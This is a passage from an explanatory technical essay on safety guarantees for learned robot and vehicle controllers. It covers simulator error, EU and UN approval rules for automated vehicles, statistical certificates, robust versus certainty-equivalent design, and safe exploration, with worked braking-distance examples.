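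A high correlation between simulated and real success rates doesn't bound the simulator's error, because correlation ignores any constant error. If a simulator adds 9 points to every policy's success rate, its correlation with reality is 1, but a policy that succeeds 90% of the time will appear 99% safe. In *PrimeSim* (2026), a comparison model had a correlation of 0.91 but underestimated the three best of eight policies by 12 to 18 points. The paper's main model ranked all eight correctly and was never off by more than 7 points. The policies' success rates ranged from 29% to 85%, so an error of 7 points did little harm to the ranking, but it would hide the difference between 99% safe and 92% safe. The "true" rates in *PrimeSim*, *BWM* and *DreamTrue* came from conventional simulators, so these papers don't show how far the models are from reality.

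The agreement also depends on which policies the researchers compare. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that visits new states or exploits a flaw in the model. The same problems affect a limit on a conventional model's error. A correlation is of little use in robust design, which needs a limit on the model's error.

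Video models are more useful for finding failures than for ruling them out. Choromanski and colleagues edited hazards into scenes and simulated the policy's behavior in them. Told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand with its gripper. Told to close a laptop, it did so without first removing the scissors on it. When the team rebuilt the scenes with props, the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways. Real trials can confirm such failures even if the model is inaccurate, but inferring safety from simulations without failures depends on the model being right. These simulations lasted only 8 seconds, and objects sometimes appeared in them out of nowhere.

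### What vehicle rules require

Regulators accept simulation as evidence, but not on its own. Under the European Union's Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles, approval tests can use simulations, test tracks and public roads but "may not be based solely on computer simulations". The approval authority must carry out or witness physical tests that suit the vehicle's intended conditions. These may include avoiding a stationary car, a pedestrian or a fallen traffic sign in the vehicle's lane.

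The manufacturer must justify how much difference it tolerates between simulated and real results. It must also estimate the uncertainty in the simulator's inputs, parameters and structure, calculate how that uncertainty affects the results, and add suitable safety margins. The regulation suggests assessing the uncertainty in structure by comparing different modelling approaches where possible, which might reveal an effect that one model leaves out. These steps resemble building a pessimistic simulator. But the rules on simulation set no numerical confidence level or formula for the margin, so two manufacturers could meet them with very different evidence.

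The regulation also asks for enough validation scenarios to ensure that the simulator will "perform in the same manner" in other scenarios. No finite number of comparisons can establish this without a further assumption, such as a smoothness constant. The physical tests are a partial safeguard, because the authority can choose their parameters and may also run physical tests to check the simulator. However, the lane-keeping test need only last 5 minutes, so such tests can expose a bad simulator but can't confirm a very low failure rate.

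The United Nations is preparing similar rules for a larger group of countries. Its forum on vehicle regulations adopted a regulation on driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026). Manufacturers will have to present a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) and monitor their vehicles in service. Virtual test tools must meet "strict credibility criteria", UN News (2026) reports. The United Nations (2026) says in a formal notice that it received the draft on 28 July and will treat it as adopted unless countries object within six months, so the regulation was still pending in early December.

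A parallel proposal for a global technical regulation requires a combination of virtual, track and real-world tests, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). In June, GlobalAutoRegs also listed a proposed amendment that would require manufacturers to document each simulator's scope and limitations. An authority could then at least check whether the final policy ever operates outside that scope.

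### A test for a given system

Such a check could follow a procedure used to rate new cars. Under Euro NCAP's *supporting protocol safe driving crash avoidance virtual testing* (2025), a manufacturer that uses simulation first submits predictions for a grid of test cases. Euro NCAP then picks some of the cases at random and tests them physically. The manufacturer doesn't know in advance which cases will be tested, so it can't tune the simulator to fit them.

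A similar test could settle the dispute for a learned policy:

1. The developer freezes the policy, the certificate, and the simulator or uncertainty set behind it.
2. An independent tester draws conditions at random from the distribution of use and runs the policy on the real machine.
3. After each run, the tester records whether the policy was safe and whether the machine's behaviour stayed inside the set at every step. For a simulator without a set, the tester instead looks for runs that were safe in simulation but unsafe in reality.

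The final policy produces these data over whole runs, so the test covers the situations the policy actually gets into, including any it learned to exploit. Unmodelled effects appear as often as they do in use. A bad model will usually fail quickly. If 5% of runs leave the set, 59 runs will include at least one escape with 95% probability. If the certificate is meant to cover every run, a single escape refutes it. The tester can also add deliberately difficult cases, such as a worn tyre on a wet road, but these can only count against the model, because they are not a random sample of the conditions of use.

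A pass is less useful. If 299 runs all stay inside the set, then with 95% confidence at least 99% of future runs will too, and a robust controller will be safe in all of those. But 299 safe runs would certify the same 99% without a model, so the model saves real trials only if later policies stay within the situations the tests covered.

For a claim of one failure in a million, it takes at least as many random runs to confirm that the set contains the real system as to confirm safety directly. A developer who wants to make such a claim with fewer than 3 million runs has to justify the set with knowledge from outside the test data, such as a physical limit on how slippery the road can become.

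## What pessimism costs in performance

Even if an uncertainty set is sure to contain the real car, a controller that is safe for every model in the set may be slower than necessary or not attempt the task, and sometimes no such controller exists. A car travelling at 10 m/s has to start braking 11.4 m from the obstacle if the designer assumes a deceleration of at least 4.4 m/s², 16.7 m away if the designer assumes at least 3 m/s², and 25 m away for 2 m/s². Lowering the assumption from 4.4 to 3 m/s² adds 5.3 m, and the smaller reduction from 3 to 2 m/s² adds 8.3 m.

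If the sensors can't detect an obstacle until it is 12 m away, the designer has to limit the speed instead. The limit is 8.5 m/s if the car can decelerate at 3 m/s², and 6.9 m/s if it can decelerate at only 2 m/s². If the set includes ice that allows only 0.5 m/s², the limit falls to about 3.5 m/s, which is a jogging pace. If the set includes total brake failure, the car can't be driven safely at any speed, so the controller has to keep it parked.

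### Loose certificates and timid controllers

A loose certificate understates how safe the system is, and a timid controller does less than it safely could.

Suppose a car starts braking at 12 m and stops in time in 99.99% of runs, but is certified at only 99% based on 299 clean stops. The certificate is loose, and a new test with 2,995 clean stops would raise the figure to 99.9% without any change to the controller. Now suppose the car starts braking at 25 m on roads where it never needs more than 12 m. Testing can measure the wasted distance, but removing it requires redesigning the controller.

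Loose bounds can lead designers to choose overly cautious controllers. If a fast controller is 99.5% safe but its bound is only 97%, a designer who needs 99% will choose a slower one. In the drone comparison, wide probability intervals similarly made the interval model's policies too cautious.

### An experiment with hidden states

In *Learning-Based Optimal Control with Performance Guarantees for Unknown Systems with Latent States*, Lefringhausen, Srithasan and colleagues (2023) measured both penalties in simulation. The controller received only a noisy measurement of one of the system's two state variables. They used 2,000 past measurements to draw 200 scenarios, each a possible combination of system equations, current state and future noise. They then looked for the lowest-effort sequence of inputs that kept the output above a required level for six time steps in all 200.

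The certificate depends on how many scenarios are enough to determine the solution, much as in Pick-to-Learn. In one run, 7 of the 200 scenarios were enough, so the probability of breaking a constraint was at most 10.2%, with 99% confidence.

The team repeated the experiment 100 times with new data and found a solution in 81 runs. The bound averaged 11.02% in those runs, and the real system broke a constraint in 4 of them, or 4.94%. That rate is less than half the average bound, but 4 violations in 81 runs are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 1.4% to 12.2%, so the bounds may not have been loose. A bound with 99% confidence also has to be above the true rate almost every time, so some gap is intended.

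If the bound is loose, computation alone could tighten it. Lefringhausen and colleagues also show how to certify a finished controller by testing it on fresh scenarios. If the controller failed in 5% of 10,000 of them, the Clopper–Pearson bound on its failure probability would be about 5.5% at the same confidence. At the speed they report, generating those scenarios would take about 12.5 hours on one processor core. The new bound would still depend on their prior assumptions about the system.

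In the other 19 runs, the software found no solution. It may have got stuck, or no input sequence may have worked in every scenario. Lefringhausen and colleagues suggest collecting more data, using a more specific prior or reducing the number of scenarios, although fewer scenarios would weaken the guarantee.

In a second experiment, Lefringhausen and colleagues no longer assumed that they knew the form of the equations. The average control effort rose from 26.6 to 81.8, even though the inputs had to work in only 100 scenarios. The team attributes the increase to more cautious inputs under greater uncertainty. The standard deviation was 292.5, so a few extreme runs probably account for much of the increase.

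### What a weaker guarantee buys

A worst-case proof may cover only a small region of starting states. In August 2026, Curcio and colleagues reported statistically verified regions that were 6.14 times as large as the mathematically certified ones for a pole-balancing cart and 224 times as large for a drone.

The mathematical certificate uses a function of the state that falls at every step, like the energy of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. A machine that starts anywhere in the certified region therefore stays there forever, but this guarantee holds only for a linear model without disturbances. The statistical certificate, of the same kind as in SMC-ES, allows up to 1% of random starts to fail and covers only a fixed number of steps, but it let the team use a nonlinear simulator and a neural network.

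The ratios therefore don't isolate the performance lost by requiring a proof, because the controller and the model changed along with the guarantee. Testing the linear controller statistically in the larger region would help separate these effects, but the published simulation results don't include such a test. The weaker guarantee was not enough by itself, since networks trained with four other methods broke constraints in 2.6% to 13.7% of runs for the cart and 5.3% to 47.6% for the drone, even in the small region.

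If the ratios compare volumes, as the paper's stated objective suggests, the drone's ratio is also less impressive than it looks. The cart has four state variables and the drone has twelve, so both ratios correspond to a region about 1.57 times as wide in each dimension. The drone's original region would then be 0.45% of the enlarged one. A controller that crashed from every state in the original region could still satisfy the 1% limit for the enlarged region, so the original region needs its own test. Curcio and colleagues report passing results for the original region too.

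Preparing a controller for disturbances doesn't always make it slower. On the physical cart without the fan, the network trained with noise settled in 58 to 85 time steps, depending on the starting position, while the network trained without noise took 699 to 941. Their guaranteed rewards in simulation didn't reflect this difference, as they were almost the same, at 445 and 448. On the physical drone, however, the network trained without noise finished the course faster but strayed further from the path.

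A safety filter can also prevent collisions without reducing task success. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026), a mobile robot navigating a room succeeded in 61.1% of 18 runs both with and without a verified filter, but the collision rate fell from 27.8% to zero with the filter. Presumably the filter mostly stopped runs that were going to fail anyway. With only 18 runs, the true collision rate with the filter could be as high as 15%.

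### Robust design compared with simpler methods

Certainty-equivalent control treats the nominal model as exactly right and uses the best controller for it. Domain randomisation trains a policy in many versions of a simulator, for example with different masses or friction, and usually maximises the policy's average score across them.

Suppose a car always slows at 5 m/s², so it needs 10 m to stop, but each measurement of the deceleration has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s². The robust controller uses a 95% lower bound on the deceleration, and the certainty-equivalent controller uses the average measurement. In the table, the robust figures assume that the average is exactly 5 m/s², and the impact speeds assume that the average is one standard error too high.

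| Measurements | Robust controller starts braking at | Distance wasted | Impact speed with certainty equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.9 m | 0.9 m | 2.2 m/s |
| 25 | 10.3 m | 0.3 m | 1.4 m/s |
| 400 | 10.1 m | 0.1 m | 0.7 m/s |

Robust design loses almost a metre when there are few measurements and almost nothing when there are many. The certainty-equivalent car risks a noticeable crash with few measurements, and even with many it has a 50% chance of hitting the obstacle, though only gently, because it leaves no margin for error.

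Certainty equivalence makes more sense when small errors have small consequences, as in following a path on an empty road. According to *Reticulating Splines*, a lecture blog on control, nobody knows how accurate a simulator has to be, and in one study of autonomous driving a simple, inaccurate model worked as well as a more accurate one.

Domain randomisation is more cautious when bad cases occur more often in the simulator and when the designer penalises crashes more heavily. Suppose the deceleration is 2 m/s² in one simulated run in 1,000 and 4.4 m/s² in the rest. Robust design starts braking 25 m ahead. Domain randomisation starts 11.4 m ahead and crashes in the rare bad case, unless the penalty for a crash is more than about 13,600 times the penalty for braking a metre earlier. More simulation doesn't change this result, but more real data might show that the bad case is impossible or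 more common than the designer thought.

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes robust methods as provably safe but hard to scale, and domain randomisation as more practical but prone to unsafe behaviour. As a compromise, it randomises the simulator and adds a penalty wherever the randomised versions predict different outcomes. The project page shows spikes in these differences when a robot stumbles or flips over. The policy can be less cautious where the predictions match, although they may all contain the same error.

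### Comparing with a trusted policy

A team that already trusts one policy can test whether a new one is at least as good. A common test accepts the new policy only if its worst-case score is higher than the old policy's best-case score. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016) showed in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* that this test can reject a policy that is certain to be better.

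In one example, the old and new policies take the same action in an uncertain situation, and that action is worth either +10 or −10. The new policy also gains 1 point elsewhere, so it scores 11 or −9. The test rejects the new policy because it compares that policy's worst score, −9, with the old policy's best, +10. But the action is worth the same to both policies, so the new one is better by 1 point in either case.

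Petrik and colleagues therefore compare the two policies under the same model and choose the new policy π that solves

max over π of min over models M of [score(π, M) − score(baseline, M)].

The baseline scores 0, so the result is never worse than the baseline if the set contains the real system. The new policy can also keep the baseline's actions where the model is poor and change them only where the model is good. Under the all-or-nothing rule described earlier, a team must either adopt the whole new policy or keep the old one.

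The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. Petrik and colleagues use an approximation that assumes the effects of the baseline's own actions are known exactly. That assumption is reasonable if the data come from running the baseline for a long time, but the safety guarantee could fail if it is wrong.

The approximation was tested on a simulated model of website customers, with results averaged over 40 runs. With few samples, certainty equivalence could produce a policy significantly worse than the baseline, while the approximation improved on the baseline more than the standard robust method did. As data accumulate, the error limits shrink, and the methods should approach the same policy.

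In a second test, the policy bought and sold energy using a battery. The battery's physics was well understood, so the only uncertainty was in how the price moved between 10 levels, rather than in the effects of 1,000 combinations of state and action. This kind of knowledge makes a robust controller less conservative without extra data.

In this work, "safe" means scoring at least as well as the baseline. If the baseline brakes too late, the new policy may too. The new policy could even collide more often and still score better if the score rewards speed enough.

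### Shrinking the set during use

A pessimistic controller can collect the data needed to replace it. Suppose a designer assumes the car can decelerate at only 2 m/s², so it starts braking 25 m before the point where it must stop. If it brakes fully, it may stop after 10 m, which shows that the road allowed 5 m/s² that time. The designer would learn little about what the brakes can do if the car braked gently over the whole 25 m.

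SOOPER, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, switches from a new policy to a cautious fallback policy when a pessimistic estimate of the total safety cost reaches the limit. The fallback policy comes from a simulator or old data. New data shrink the set of plausible models and lower the estimate, so the new policy can act more often.

The new policy trains in a learned model, where a run ends whenever the cautious policy would take over. The final reward is a pessimistic estimate of the cautious policy's future reward, so the new policy learns to avoid takeovers when it can safely earn more. It also gets a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain.

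The team tested SOOPER on a small race car that had to drive around three tyres to a goal. Over five training runs, SOOPER earned about twice the cautious policy's reward on average and stayed within the safety limit. The cautious policy therefore gave up about half of a reward the car could earn within the same limit. As in the race-car test by Vignola and colleagues, the limit applies only to the average cost. The proof also requires reliable uncertainty estimates, which in this test came from an ensemble of neural networks.

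Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, aim for safety at every moment. Their algorithm follows only plans that obey the constraints and return to a known safe region under every model in the set. It also looks for plans that would produce useful data. Because it replans continually, the machine doesn't have to return to the safe region until it has learned enough.

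In simulated drone flying and car racing, Prajapat and colleagues measured how far each controller strayed from what a controller with perfect knowledge would have done. Their algorithm's total deviation was about ten times lower than that of either a controller that did not learn or a method that explored first and pursued the task afterwards.

A car that explores safely by changing its behaviour gradually will never get from one safe way of driving to another if the two are separated by unsafe ones. Prajapat and colleagues also prove that the amount of data needed can grow at least as fast as the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error can take at least four times as much data.

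A team can also replace an overly cautious policy by testing a less cautious one before deploying it. In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) train candidate policies in a simulator and evaluate them on data from real runs of the current safe policy, using the importance weights described earlier. A sequential test gives an upper bound on a candidate's average safety cost, and the candidate replaces the current policy if the bound is below the limit. The chance of ever deploying an unsafe policy stays below a fixed level, however many candidates the team tests.

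The simulator can be badly wrong without affecting this guarantee, so the designer doesn't need to make it pessimistic. But the guarantee assumes a known limit on the importance weights, and the test needs more data when that limit is large. A policy that always brakes gently can't provide evidence about hard braking, so a team may have to reach a more aggressive policy through a series of small changes.

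### How to tell that a controller is too pessimistic

A clean safety record doesn't show that a controller is more cautious than it needs to be. If the target is 99% safety and the car completes 10,000 runs without a collision, the failure rate is at most 0.03% at 95% confidence, well below the 1% the target allows. The certificate understated the controller's safety, but a faster controller might have failed far more often.

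For the braking car, the useful measurement is its stopping distance under full braking. Suppose the controller starts braking at 25 m and the longest of 299 full-braking stops is 12.2 m. If conditions stay the same, we can be 95% confident that at least 99% of future stops will need no more than 12.2 m. For a 99% target, the controller therefore starts braking at least 12.8 m too early.

Testers can measure how often a safety filter intervenes needlessly by replacing the obstacle with a foam block and letting the network ignore a random sample of the filter's interventions. If the network completes all of 299 such runs safely, testers can be 95% confident that at least 99% of the interventions were unnecessary. To decide whether the filter is too strict, they also need to know how often it intervenes and how bad the outcomes would be without the remaining 1% of interventions.

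Prajapat and colleagues' stopping rule measures how much pessimism reduces performance, without running a risky controller. It compares the best plan that is safe under every model in the set with the best plan that is safe under at least one. If the first takes 20 seconds per lap and the second takes 19, removing all remaining uncertainty would save at most about a second. If the second takes 12 seconds, more data could be worth collecting. The comparison is valid only if the set contains a model that matches the real car.

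Whether a set is too pessimistic also depends on the safety target. Data from 299 or even 3,000 stops can't show that assuming a deceleration of 2 m/s² is too pessimistic for a target of one failure in a million. A road that slippery could be a hundred times more common than the target allows and still probably not appear in the data.
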